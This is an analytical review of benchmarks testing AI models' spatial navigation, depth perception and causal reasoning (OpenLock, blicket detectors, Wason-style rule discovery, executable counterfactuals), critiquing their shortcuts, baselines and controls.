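Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost on Campus*, argue that indoor scenes make it easy to navigate by association, since a model looking for a refrigerator can head for the kitchen. They built a simulated university campus from more than 50,000 video frames. An agent sees views ahead and to each side, and an image of a goal that is 5 to 25 metres away. It has to walk to the goal and declare that it has arrived.

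The benchmark also has 6,000 questions about what agents saw on such walks, 1,000 for each of six abilities. Zheng and colleagues checked these for shortcuts by giving Qwen3.5-27B only the text. The table compares its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common answer.

| Question | Text only | Most common answer | Chance | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which moves link these views? | 44.2% | 46.6% | 16.7% | 82.5% |
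| What will the agent see after these moves? | 26.5% | 27.2% | 25.0% | 55.3% |
| Is the agent getting closer to the goal? | 26.9% | 26.9% | 23.3% | 61.7% |
| Which view lies on the way to the goal? | 25.7% | 26.9% | 25.0% | 72.2% |
| Where on the map is the agent or the goal? | 25.8% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| Where has this object gone? | 33.0% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The images clearly matter for every type of question, but the first row shows why chance can be the wrong standard. Eight models averaged 64.9% on it, the highest of the six averages, and Zheng and colleagues count it among the models' stronger abilities. But a fixed answer gets 46.6%, so the models achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over that. By this measure, they did almost as well on predicting the next view, which Zheng and colleagues call a major weakness. They averaged 49.8% there, or 31% of the possible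 improvement over a fixed answer.

In the last row, the text-only model scored 7 points higher than always choosing the most common answer would. That gap is too large to be chance over 1,000 questions, so the wording or the options must contain clues to the answer. Qwen3.5-27B also had no chance to learn the benchmark's patterns. A program generated all 6,000 questions, as with most of VSI-Bench, so the Stress-Test would be a sensible next check.

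For navigation, Zheng and colleagues ran several simple programs on 150 of the walks, much as the Animal-AI researchers had done in their arena. A program that moved at random stopped within 5 metres of the goal in 0.7% of attempts, one that was biased toward moving forward in 2.7%, and one that chose the move with the best visual match to the goal image in 6.7%. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 36.7%, so it was doing more than wandering or matching images in this simple way.

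None of these baselines tests an agent that walks sensibly without knowing the goal. Zheng and colleagues took starts and goals from the routes they had filmed on campus and told the models to prefer paved roads, so a model might come near some goals just by following a path. Running the same model without the goal image would measure this directly.

Requiring the agent to declare its arrival offers some protection against counting a walk as a success when the agent merely passes the goal. InternVL3.5-8B passed within 5 metres of the goal in 48.6% of the full set of 1,500 walks, but it stopped there in only 13.7%. It travelled 44 metres on average, far enough to pass many goals without recognising them.

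Zheng and colleagues also built an indoor version with distances and success limits scaled down to one fifth. Under the stricter limit, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 59.3% of indoor walks and 9.9% of outdoor ones. This is consistent with indoor scenes offering more shortcuts, but the two settings differ in many other ways, and they don't attribute the gap to any one difference.

### When height stands in for distance

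Withholding the picture can't reveal a misleading cue inside it. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, studied one that comes from perspective. If a level camera at height H photographs flat ground, a point at distance Z appears below the horizon by

y = fH/Z,

where f is the camera's focal length. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres up, a point 3 metres away appears 500 pixels below the horizon, and one 6 metres away appears 250 pixels below it. Farther things on the ground therefore appear higher in the picture. The rule fails for objects that hang from a ceiling or stand on a shelf.

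Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two existing benchmarks by whether the rule gives the right answer. In CV-Bench, the rule is right for 363 of 600 questions and wrong for 65. In the other 172, the two objects are at nearly the same height. A program that followed the rule and guessed when the heights were similar would score about 75%. Two of the three models that Min and colleagues started from, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 69.2% and 70.3%, so their scores are not evidence that they can judge depth in any other way.

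Separating the questions by whether the rule works is more informative. On EmbSpatial-Bench, a test with indoor scenes, the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B correctly answered 73.3% of the questions where the rule works and 41.7% of those where it fails. Every model that Min and colleagues tested did worse where the rule fails. But photographs that break the rule may also be harder for other reasons, such as one object partly hiding another.

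To isolate the cue, Min and colleagues made SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated pictures that look straight along a square corridor. Each picture contains two objects at fixed distances, which can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. Each object can take 16 positions around the corridor, which gives 256 arrangements, and the farther object is higher in some and lower in others. They rendered each arrangement 12 times with different shapes, colours, sizes and lighting. They asked about each picture in four ways, two with the answer "yes" and two with "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

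| Model | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 51.0% | 41.9% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B after 400,000 spatial examples | 97.1% | 60.7% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B after 2 million spatial examples | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.3% |

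The results for NVILA-Lite-2B show that more training can strengthen a shortcut before weakening it. After 400,000 examples, the model was much more accurate overall, but the difference between the two columns had grown from 9 points to 36. After 2 million, it was down to 4. But a small difference is reassuring only when accuracy is high. Molmo-7B scored exactly 50% in both columns after brief training, presumably because it gave the same answer every time.

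Min and colleagues also looked for the confusion inside the models. They asked each question twice with the two objects swapped, and recorded how the model's internal activity changed. Averaging these changes gives a direction in the space of activity for each relation, such as "above" or "far". They then calculated

index = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)],

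where cos measures how closely two directions align. The index is zero if the model represents height and distance independently, and positive if "above" resembles "far". It was positive for every model they report. For NVILA-Lite-2B it was 0.539 before the extra training and 0.550 after 2 million examples, although by then the model got nearly all the tunnel questions right. A model can evidently keep the two ideas entangled and still answer correctly in simple scenes. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the same trained model was right on only 41.1% of the questions that break the rule.

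Height and size are both legitimate clues to distance, and people use them too. They become shortcuts when a model keeps following them against clear evidence from the rest of the picture. In a second set of tunnel pictures, Min and colleagues varied the objects' sizes while keeping their distances fixed. After 2 million training examples, Molmo-7B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.89 when the farther object was much smaller than the nearer one, and 0.64 when it was much larger. Height had made a difference of only 0.07 for this model, so testing height alone would have made its judgement of depth look more robust than it was.

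SpatialTunnel may have a shortcut of its own. Every object sits on a surface of the corridor, and the corridor recedes towards the middle of the picture, so the object closer to the middle is usually farther away. This rule should always hold when one object is more than about 1.4 times as far away as the other. Placing some objects in mid-air would make the rule unreliable.

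## OpenLock: carrying a causal structure to a new room

OpenLock is a virtual escape room that tests whether a player can learn how a lock works in one room and use that knowledge in another. The levers change places between rooms, but the lock keeps the same causal structure. The player can push any lever immediately, so getting lost can't explain a failure, as it could in MultiNet's mazes, where an agent had to find its way to a switch before trying it.

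### Seven levers and a door

*Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task. Seven levers surround a robot arm, and the room has one locked door. In the full version, four of the levers are active and the other three never move. The player has 30 attempts to find three ways of opening the door. Each attempt allows two lever movements and one push on the door, and then the room resets.

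The lock follows one of two hidden structures. In a common-cause room, one lever frees several others. Pushing lever A frees B, C and D, and pushing any of these then unlocks the door, so the solutions are A–B, A–C and A–D. In a common-effect room, any one of several levers frees the same lever. Pushing A, B or C frees D, which unlocks the door when pushed, so the solutions are A–D, B–D and C–D. An active lever doesn't move if the player pushes it before it is freed.

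A player that has memorised "upper left, then lower right" will fail in the next room, where those levers do something else. Players can reuse only the pattern, such as "one lever comes first in every solution". They have to find all three solutions because one solution alone, such as A–B, fits both structures.

A lever's position in one room does not help players in the next, but its colour could in the 2018 rooms, where active levers were always grey and inactive ones white. Nobody told the players what the colours meant, but they could easily find out because white levers never moved.

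### What luck and feedback would achieve

Three of the 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs of different levers open the door. Suppose a player tries untested pairs at random and notices only whether the door opens. The three solutions split the 39 failures into four runs with an average length of 39/4 = 9.75. The player therefore finds the first solution at attempt 10.75 on average, and the last at 3 × 10.75 = 32.25. About 35% of such players would find all three within 30 attempts. If a failed game counts as 30 attempts, players would average 27.6 attempts per game.

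Watching which levers move shortens the search. A lever that doesn't move when the player pushes it first can't begin a solution, so one push rules out six pairs. In a common-cause room, only one lever moves at the start. The player can test two levers per attempt until it finds that one, then try that lever with each of the other six, half of which work.

| What the player uses | First solution | All three |
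|---|---|---|
| Random untested pairs | 10.75 | 32.25 |
| Random untested pairs of active levers | 3.25 | 9.75 |
| Movement of the levers (common-cause room) | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Movement, the structure and which levers are active | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The second row shows how effective colour could be as a shortcut. A player that knows only that grey levers move has 12 pairs to try instead of 42, and needs 3.25 attempts to find the first solution without knowing anything about the structure.

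### Students and reinforcement learning agents

The 2018 experiment had a control for this. Edmonds and colleagues divided 240 students into six groups of 40. Two groups, one for each structure, played five rooms, each with four active levers. The other four groups practised in six easier rooms, each with three active levers and two solutions, before playing one room with four active levers. This last room had the same structure as the practice rooms for two of these groups and the opposite structure for the other two.

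All four groups had the same amount of practice with the arm, the levers and the colours, but students who had practised on the same causal structure as the final room needed significantly fewer attempts in both kinds of room. Knowledge of the colours can't explain that difference, so these students must have transferred some knowledge of the structure.

Edmonds and colleagues also trained DDQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm, giving it 300 attempts per room instead of 30 and running it through the practice rooms 100 times. When it trained only on rooms with four active levers, it opened the door less often as training went on. In a 2019 follow-up, *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues tried several other algorithms with 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. Three learned to solve the task. But practice with three active levers helped only one algorithm,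 in only one of the two structures, and hindered the learners in every other case. The algorithms that succeeded saw the same few rooms repeatedly, so they could have learned each room separately.

The follow-up also presented a program with one part that learned which colours, positions and actions go with movement, and another that learned which structures had worked before. According to the supplement to *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, the program did worse with the structure part switched off but followed similar trends. However, whether practice matched the final room then made no significant difference. A player's improvement from room to room may therefore reflect cues alone, and the comparison of matched with mismatched practice is much better evidence that the player learned a structure.

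### Four language models in a single room

Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, gave the full task to four language models. Each model played about 30 games with each structure. In the text version, the model read the position, colour and state of every lever, and a message after each action reported what had changed. In the image version, it got this information only from pictures. A third version combined the two. The human figures come from 80 of the students in the 2018 study.

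| Player | Input | Success, common cause | Success, common effect | Attempts, common cause | Attempts, common effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Display | 65.0% | 65.0% | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Text | 100.0% | 66.7% | 11.8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Images | 38.7% | 10.3% | 26.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Both | 66.7% | 50.0% | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Text | 67.7% | 86.7% | 16.9 | 14.6 |
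| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Images | 45.2% | 64.5% | 22.9 | 19.8 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Both | 86.7% | 93.3% | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Both | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Text | 96.7% | 86.2% | 18.6 | 20.1 |

When given text, three of the models needed significantly fewer attempts than people, and DeepSeek needed about as many. Gemini came close to the 7.0 attempts that a careful search takes in a common-cause room. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they could read which levers had moved, while the students had to watch a display and learn to work the arm.

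Images made the task harder for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, as they did for many models in the maze benchmarks. With images alone, GPT-5.2 averaged 27.55 attempts, almost exactly what random guessing would give. Claude did worse with images alone than with images and text together, but adding images to the text did not significantly change its number of attempts.

### An asymmetry that people share

Xiang and colleagues report that one structure was easier than the other for the models but not for people. They suggest that the models rely on patterns learned from their training text, where reasoning from cause to effect may be more or less common than the reverse. They argue that an abstract understanding of causes should work equally well in both directions.

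The evidence for the human half of this contrast is weak. The students in their comparison took 2.6 more attempts with the common-effect structure, but the difference was not significant. However, the 2018 experiment found the common-effect structure significantly harder in the fifth room with four active levers and in the final room after practice.

The task itself may explain the asymmetry. In a common-cause room, once the first lever has moved, any other active lever will unlock the door. In a common-effect room, the player can push a correct first lever and then waste the attempt on another first lever, which moves but leaves the door locked. Edmonds and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their reinforcement learning agents and in their own program, neither of which was trained on text.

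Gemini's preference for the common-cause structure therefore needs no special explanation. GPT-5.2's gap of eight attempts is much larger than the students', so the task may not account for all of it. Claude showed the opposite preference, but its difference in attempts was not significant, and the difference between 21 successes out of 31 and 26 out of 30 could be due to chance.

### Solutions from another room

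For the transfer test, Xiang and colleagues added three written solutions to the prompt, all from a different room with the same structure. Each solution identified the levers to push by their position. People practiced in earlier rooms instead. The table shows the average number of attempts with and without this help.

| Player | Without help | With help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33.0% |
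| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19.3% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | −17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +10.5% |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were significant. Claude may also have improved, but its scores varied so much that, with about 60 games in each condition, a real saving of three attempts would have failed to reach significance more than half the time.

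Xiang and colleagues give the most weight to how quickly a player finds the first solution in the new room. That solution gives the player a strong clue to the others, so finding the rest quickly may have little to do with earlier experience. A speedup on the first solution can come only from something the player brought into the room.

People took 8.97 attempts to find the first solution without practice and 4.99 with it, while none of the models improved significantly. Some models did improve on the second solution. With practice, Gemini's attempts fell from 3.30 to 1.13 and DeepSeek's from 7.52 to 5.57. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply an abstract structure as soon as they enter a room, whereas the models can use one only after orienting themselves. They call this a qualitative difference and a fundamental limitation of current models.

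### What the first solution measures

This argument is weak because knowing the structure hardly helps the player find the first solution. The player doesn't know which lever has which role and has to find out by pushing them. If it knows which four levers are active and watches how they move, knowing the structure of a common-cause room saves it no attempts on the first solution, because it would search the same way regardless. In a common-effect room, the same player benefits only if the first lever it pushes is the shared one, which doesn't move. That happens one time in four and saves about one attempt, so the average saving is about a quarter of an attempt.

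The benefit of knowing the structure comes after the first solution. If A–B has opened the door, a player that knows it is in a common-cause room will keep A and change the second lever, while a player that knows it is in a common-effect room will keep B and change the first. A player that doesn't know the structure has to guess which lever to keep.

The students' improvement of about four attempts on the first solution therefore probably came largely from something else. They may have searched less carefully than this ideal player, in which case practice could have taught them to watch the levers. Colour is another possible explanation. After six practice rooms, the students had good reason to ignore the white levers, and random guessing among the grey ones takes only 3.25 attempts, fewer than the practised students needed. The models' written solutions named levers by position, which changed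 from room to room, so they couldn't convey the colour cue.

An earlier analysis of the practice rooms fits this account. In *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, Edmonds, Qi and colleagues (2019) counted attempts separately for the first and second solutions. The number of attempts needed to find the first solution fell significantly after the first room and again after a later one, while the number needed to find the second fell significantly only after the first room. They attribute human learning in this task to a mixture of associations, such as the link between grey and movement, and knowledge of structure.

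Gemini also had less room to improve on the first solution, because without any examples it needed 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed after practice.

Without examples, Gemini averaged 9.08 attempts to find all three solutions. The first took 4.75 and the second 3.30, which leaves 1.03 for the third, so after two solutions it almost always went straight to the last one. With examples, it also went almost straight to the second, and the first took at most 5.2 attempts. We would expect this from a player that had learned the structure from the examples, since they helped with the second solution, where knowing the structure should help.

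An average of 1.13 attempts also suggests that Gemini could tell which levers were active. In a common-cause room, a player that knew the structure but not which levers were active would need 1.75 attempts on average to find the second solution. Xiang and colleagues report that colours varied between rooms, but some visible feature may still have distinguished active levers from inactive ones within a room.

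The 2026 study lacks a mismatched condition, the control that made the 2018 result convincing. Researchers could give Gemini solutions from a common-effect room before it plays a common-cause one. If Gemini had been using the causal structure, it should keep the wrong lever after its first success and need more attempts for the second. If the examples had only made the task clearer, mismatched examples should help as much as matched ones.

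The conclusion fits GPT-5.2 better, because the examples it received showed the structure plainly and it still did not improve significantly on either the first or the second solution. But one model's failure to use three written examples is a much narrower finding than a general lack of abstract causal structure.

### Reading about a structure and living with it

Models can evidently reason with an abstract structure when somebody describes it. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, told more than 20 models that either of two independent causes could produce an effect, then asked for probabilities. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, since there is less left to explain. They measure this "explaining away" as

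EA = P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the causes and E is the effect. People averaged about 0.1, and most models scored considerably higher. Most models also treated the causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, which people often fail to do.

In one condition, Dettki and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string of ten characters. Most models still followed the stated structure more strictly than people had with the original stories, so familiar subject matter can't fully explain the models' strictness. People seem to be less strict because they allow for causes that nobody has mentioned, which is often sensible outside a laboratory. The experiment gave the models the structure, while OpenLock requires a player to infer it.

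The students in OpenLock also learned differently from the models. They had worked through six rooms, making mistakes and seeing the results, while the models read three finished solutions that included no failures. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested what models learn from their own experience, using a text version of Alchemy, a game in which the player uses potions to make stones more valuable. Hidden rules determine what each potion does, and they stay the same for ten rounds while the supply of stones and potions changes.

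By default, none of the four models did significantly better in the last five rounds than in the first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this was apparently because it had already learned enough in the first round to do well. When Sawyer and colleagues had the models summarise their observations after each round, all except o4-mini improved significantly. The models had received the same evidence without the summaries, so at least part of their difficulty was in combining it.

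Sawyer and colleagues also changed the rules halfway through a longer game without telling the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fully when they had summaries and some general information about the game, but their scores collapsed when they had neither. A fairer repeat of the OpenLock comparison would let models play six practice rooms, with and without summaries, before a final room with either the same causal structure or a different one.

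## The blicket detector: choosing one's own experiments

Researchers can use the blicket detector, a test from developmental psychology, to measure how much players gain by choosing their own experiments, which the OpenLock comparison did not measure. Because the whole task is putting objects on a machine, the test also avoids a problem in MultiNet, where agents hardly ever tried the switches.

"Blicket" is a made-up word for an object that can light up the machine. Blickets look no different from other objects, so the player has to find them by testing. Under the any-one rule, which psychologists call disjunctive, a single blicket is enough to light the machine. Under the all-together rule, which they call conjunctive, the machine lights only when every blicket is on it at once. In most versions, the player also has to work out which rule applies.

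Lighting the machine does not count as success. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* that an agent rewarded for lighting the machine would put every object on it, a shortcut that works under both rules.

### Thirty-two hypotheses

Each of N objects either is or isn't a blicket, so there are 2^N possible sets of blickets. Either rule could apply to each set, which gives 2 × 2^N = 2^(N+1) hypotheses, or 32 for four objects and 512 for eight.

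No test can tell some of these possibilities apart. If there is only one blicket, the two rules make the same predictions, and if there are none, the machine never lights under either rule. With four objects, that leaves 26 distinguishable possibilities with at least one blicket.

Suppose the objects are A, B, C and D, and the machine needs A and B together. Three well-chosen tests are enough to find this out.

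| Test | Result | Any-one hypotheses left | All-together hypotheses left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| A and B | On | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| A alone | Off | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B alone | Off | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The player never has to test C or D. The last two tests rule out the any-one rule. Under the all-together rule, the machine lights only when every blicket is on it, and it lit without C and D, so neither is a blicket. The player was lucky with the first test, though, since there are six pairs to choose from.

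Now suppose the player tests one object at a time. All four tests leave the machine off, and 13 hypotheses remain: the two with no blickets, and 11 in which two or more objects must be on the machine together. The player could tell these apart only by testing objects in combination, which someone with this habit never does. Under the any-one rule, the same four tests would reveal every blicket, so an evaluation that used only any-one machines would not expose the habit's weakness.

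The all-together rule is inherently no harder than the any-one rule. A player can start with all four objects on the machine and take each off in turn, putting it back before removing the next. The light goes out exactly when a blicket is missing. More generally, any plan for the any-one rule works equally well for the all-together rule if the player swaps which objects are on and off the machine in each test. A player who does much worse under one rule therefore has a preference in how it tests or what it concludes.

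### The any-one bias

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that language models also tend to assume any one blicket can light the machine. They turned the task into a text game in which the model moves one object at a time, reads whether the light is on, and finally answers true or false to whether each object is a blicket. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and other models reliably solved machines that any one blicket could light, but struggled with matched machines that needed all the blickets together, which an ideal tester would solve every time. The bias appeared in models of different families and sizes and with several prompt styles. Accuracy also fell as the task became more complex.

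A model could fail this game by choosing poor tests or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good ones. To examine conclusions separately, GX-Chen and colleagues gave models a written record of tests, copied from experiments with people. The record began with examples suggesting that one blicket was enough to light the machine, that two were needed, or neither. In the tests of new objects that followed, neither A nor B lit the machine alone, A and C lit it together, and nobody tried C alone. A is therefore a blicket if the machine needs both A and C, but not if C is enough by itself.

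The original study by Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, compared how children and adults learn from such evidence. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the children and adults did equally well when the examples pointed to individual blocks, but the children did substantially better when the examples pointed to combinations. Researchers found the same pattern in low-income families in Peru. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the models' answers were more like adults' than children's, and suggest that the models picked up the bias from human writing.

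This part of the evidence does not show a clear mistake. The final tests fit both rules, and a person who has seen many light switches and few machines that need two objects has some reason to expect the any-one rule. The free-exploration game is better evidence of a shortcut, because the model could have run a test that settled the question. Dettki and colleagues also found, using questions about two independent causes, that models do not share adult habits in general.

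GX-Chen and colleagues largely removed the bias without retraining the model by having it propose many different hypotheses, give them all equal weight, and choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. In games with eight objects, a longer initial list led to better tests and better answers, and the gap in performance between the rules disappeared. The instruction to eliminate hypotheses can't explain why longer lists helped more. The model could evidently reason about the all-together rule once it was on the list, so the main problem was probably that the model rarely considered that rule.

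### From trained agents to children

Earlier agents had more basic difficulties. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents on machines with three objects. The agents learned their training machines, but none did well on causal structures held back for the test. The agents soon learned to tell which rule applied, but could not work out which objects were blickets. The researchers suspect memorisation, but caution that there were only a handful of structures, so holding some back left little to learn from.

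In the same study, scores depended heavily on the length of exploration. One program learned from records of a random player that could stop testing and start the quiz at any time, and often did so after a step or two. The program earned an average of 0.16 points out of 3. When the player had to explore for at least 15 steps first, the program averaged 2.37.

Children aged four and five rarely stop so early. The 85 children in the experiment by Kosoy, Liu and colleagues took less than 30 seconds on average to light the machine, then kept testing for minutes. Of those who had first seen an example of each rule, 71% collected enough evidence to determine the answer, compared with 32% of the others. About two thirds also tried the same objects in a different order. Order didn't matter under either rule, but nobody had told the children that.

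### Watching someone else's experiments

Choosing tests could help participants by producing better evidence or by helping them understand the evidence better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues separated these explanations in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (June 2026) with a control that psychologists call yoking. One participant tests four objects freely and stops when ready. A passive participant watches the same tests and results in the same order, then answers the same questions. Since both see identical evidence, better evidence can't explain any difference in their answers.

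A third group, the "proposers", also suggested tests but received the results of their active partner's tests instead. Each group had 102 adults, half with each rule. The table gives the results for the all-together rule.

| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 69% | 82% |
| Passive | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

With 51 people in each cell, the active group's 24-point lead in finding the objects is unlikely to be chance, but its 13-point lead in naming the rule could be. Samiei and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments underestimated how good adults are at all-together rules because participants had to watch instead of choosing their own tests.

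They also infer from the proposers that people need to see the results of the tests they plan. But the proposers' score is so low that their task may have confused them. Someone who suggests testing A and then sees the result for B and C could easily attribute the result to the wrong objects. A group that proposed tests but saw the partner's choice clearly marked before each result would help rule this out.

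Samiei and colleagues ran six language models in the active condition, always with two blickets among the four objects. The table counts the games in which a player got both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | All-together rule | Any-one rule | Tests per solved all-together game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
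| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

DeepSeek Reasoner has the clearest any-one bias, with a perfect score under the any-one rule and a third of that under the all-together rule. GPT-5 has almost none and did better than the average person under both rules. However, its 24 games were six arrangements of blickets played four times each, which is weaker evidence than 24 different games. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" humans on the all-together rule, but they defined top humans as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

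Some people may have failed because they stopped testing too soon. People averaged 9.6 tests in all-together games, and those who succeeded averaged 11.2, so those who failed averaged about six.

The study had no passive condition for models, so it measured only how well they do when they choose their own tests. It therefore can't establish Samiei and colleagues' claim that models don't consistently gain from choosing. Giving each model the record of another player's tests would supply the missing comparison.

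### When the rule changes

By April 2026, the plain task had become too easy for some agents. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five objects and up to 75 actions, and it solved every any-one and all-together machine. They kept these conditions as a reference, since an agent that always succeeds in them clearly understands the machine and both rules.

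In the harder version, the machine at first lights only when two objects are used together. After it has lit three times, the rule changes without warning, and a different object now lights it on its own. The agent has to notice that a conclusion it had good reason to believe is no longer true.

Alderete and colleagues compared three setups. The first gave the agent only the instructions. The second led it through four phases: testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the conclusion. The third added a smaller model that alerted the agent to signs that the rule had changed.

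| Set-up | Correct, all games | Stopped after exactly three lightings | Correct, when the agent lit the machine again after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 96 of 110 | 12 | 79 of 81 |
| Four phases | 85 of 110 | 24 | 74 of 75 |
| Phases and monitor | 98 of 110 | 10 | 94 of 96 |

The first column reflects luck as well as reasoning. An agent that lights the machine three times and then answers is always marked wrong, although it has seen no sign of a change. An agent that answers earlier is marked right without having to deal with the change. The three-test solution in the four-object example lights the machine only once, so an efficient tester would pass without reaching the difficult part.

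The last column excludes both kinds of game, and there the set-ups barely differ. They did differ after a harder change, which required three new objects to be together. In one run, the agent with phases and a monitor solved all such games, compared with 80% for the agent with instructions only. In a larger run, Alderete and colleagues attributed 94% of the improvement to the phases. But they adopted this measure only after seeing earlier results, and it selects games by how long the agent kept testing. The set-ups themselves affect that, so the remaining games may not be equally hard for all three.

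None of the three set-ups performed especially well when the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, with scores between 73% and 77%.

### Tests that can prove a guess wrong

People often look for evidence that agrees with what they already believe, a habit called confirmation bias. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers", but someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples that fit this guess, such as 8, 10, 12, will never learn that it is wrong.

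Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted this game for language models. The model states a guess before every test, so they can classify the test. It is compatible if it fits the guess and incompatible if it doesn't. Their measure is

I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests,

and a low value indicates confirmation bias. In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was right had an average ratio of 1.79, while the others averaged 0.24.

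Models with higher ratios tended to solve more number games. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts developed for people. One instructs the player to take a property of the last test and try its opposite, and the other instructs the player to find two complementary rules instead of one. For the six models that reasoned before answering, these prompts raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. For the five that answered directly, the first prompt helped slightly and the second hurt slightly.

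They then used the first prompt in a blicket game with four or eight objects. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 86%, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 1.31. Without reasoning, the model's ratio also rose, from 1.00 to 1.33, but its success rate fell from 64% to 56%, so running more incompatible tests evidently doesn't guarantee better tests.

The problem lies partly in the measure. As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, a compatible test can prove a guess wrong when the true rule is narrower than the guess. Suppose A and B together have lit an all-together machine, and the player guesses that either would light it alone. Testing A alone counts as compatible because the machine should light if the guess is right. But the machine stays off, which refutes the guess. In the four-object example, this was one of the most useful tests available. Counting how many hypotheses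 each test eliminates, as Samiei and colleagues did, is a better measure of how well a player tests.

A transfer test gives stronger evidence that models can learn to choose better tests. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests produced under the "opposites" prompt in number games. Without the prompt, the trained models then did better on blickets than the original models, though not as well as the originals did with the prompt.

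### Ruling out remembered facts

A model asked whether smoking causes cancer can answer from memory. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did much worse on causal questions about events more recent than their training data. Invented objects guard against this because a model can't have read which ones are blickets. But the test is famous, and a model may know from the literature that researchers usually use one of two rules. Samiei and colleagues therefore called their objects "nexioms". Having a model play the same games under both names would show whether recognising the test helps it.

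Another control generates fresh causal questions from computer code. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, give a model a short program, one input and the resulting output, but hide a second value, r, that also affected the result. They then ask what the output would have been with a different input and the same r. One of their programs works like this, with r a whole number from 2 to 8:

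- If x is over 15 and r is below 5, the output is x + r.
- If x is over 15 and r is 5 or more, the output is r × x.
- Otherwise, the output is r − x.

Suppose x was 20 and the output was 23, and the model is asked what the output would have been if x had been 10. It first has to infer the hidden value r, which it needs to compute the new output. Multiplying would have given at least 100, so the program must have added, and r was 3. The model then changes x to 10, keeps r at 3, and predicts 3 − 10 = −7.

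Vashishtha and colleagues made a matched version of each question that reveals r, so the model only has to apply the change and predict the result. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when r was hidden, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. On programs with loops, most models without extended reasoning scored below 10% when r was hidden but could score over 70% when it was revealed. These models could run the code, so hiding r must have caused the difference.

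It is less clear why it did. In many of the programs, several values of r fit the observed output, and the model must list every answer that could result, whereas the matched version has only one answer. A model could therefore understand the problem and still lose marks by missing a value or slipping in a longer calculation. Trying every possible r is a sound method when there are only seven values, much like written search in a maze, though Vashishtha and colleagues count it as a failure of reasoning. A third version could give the model the full list of possible values and ask for the output of each. If accuracy stayed low, working back to the hidden value would not be the main difficulty.

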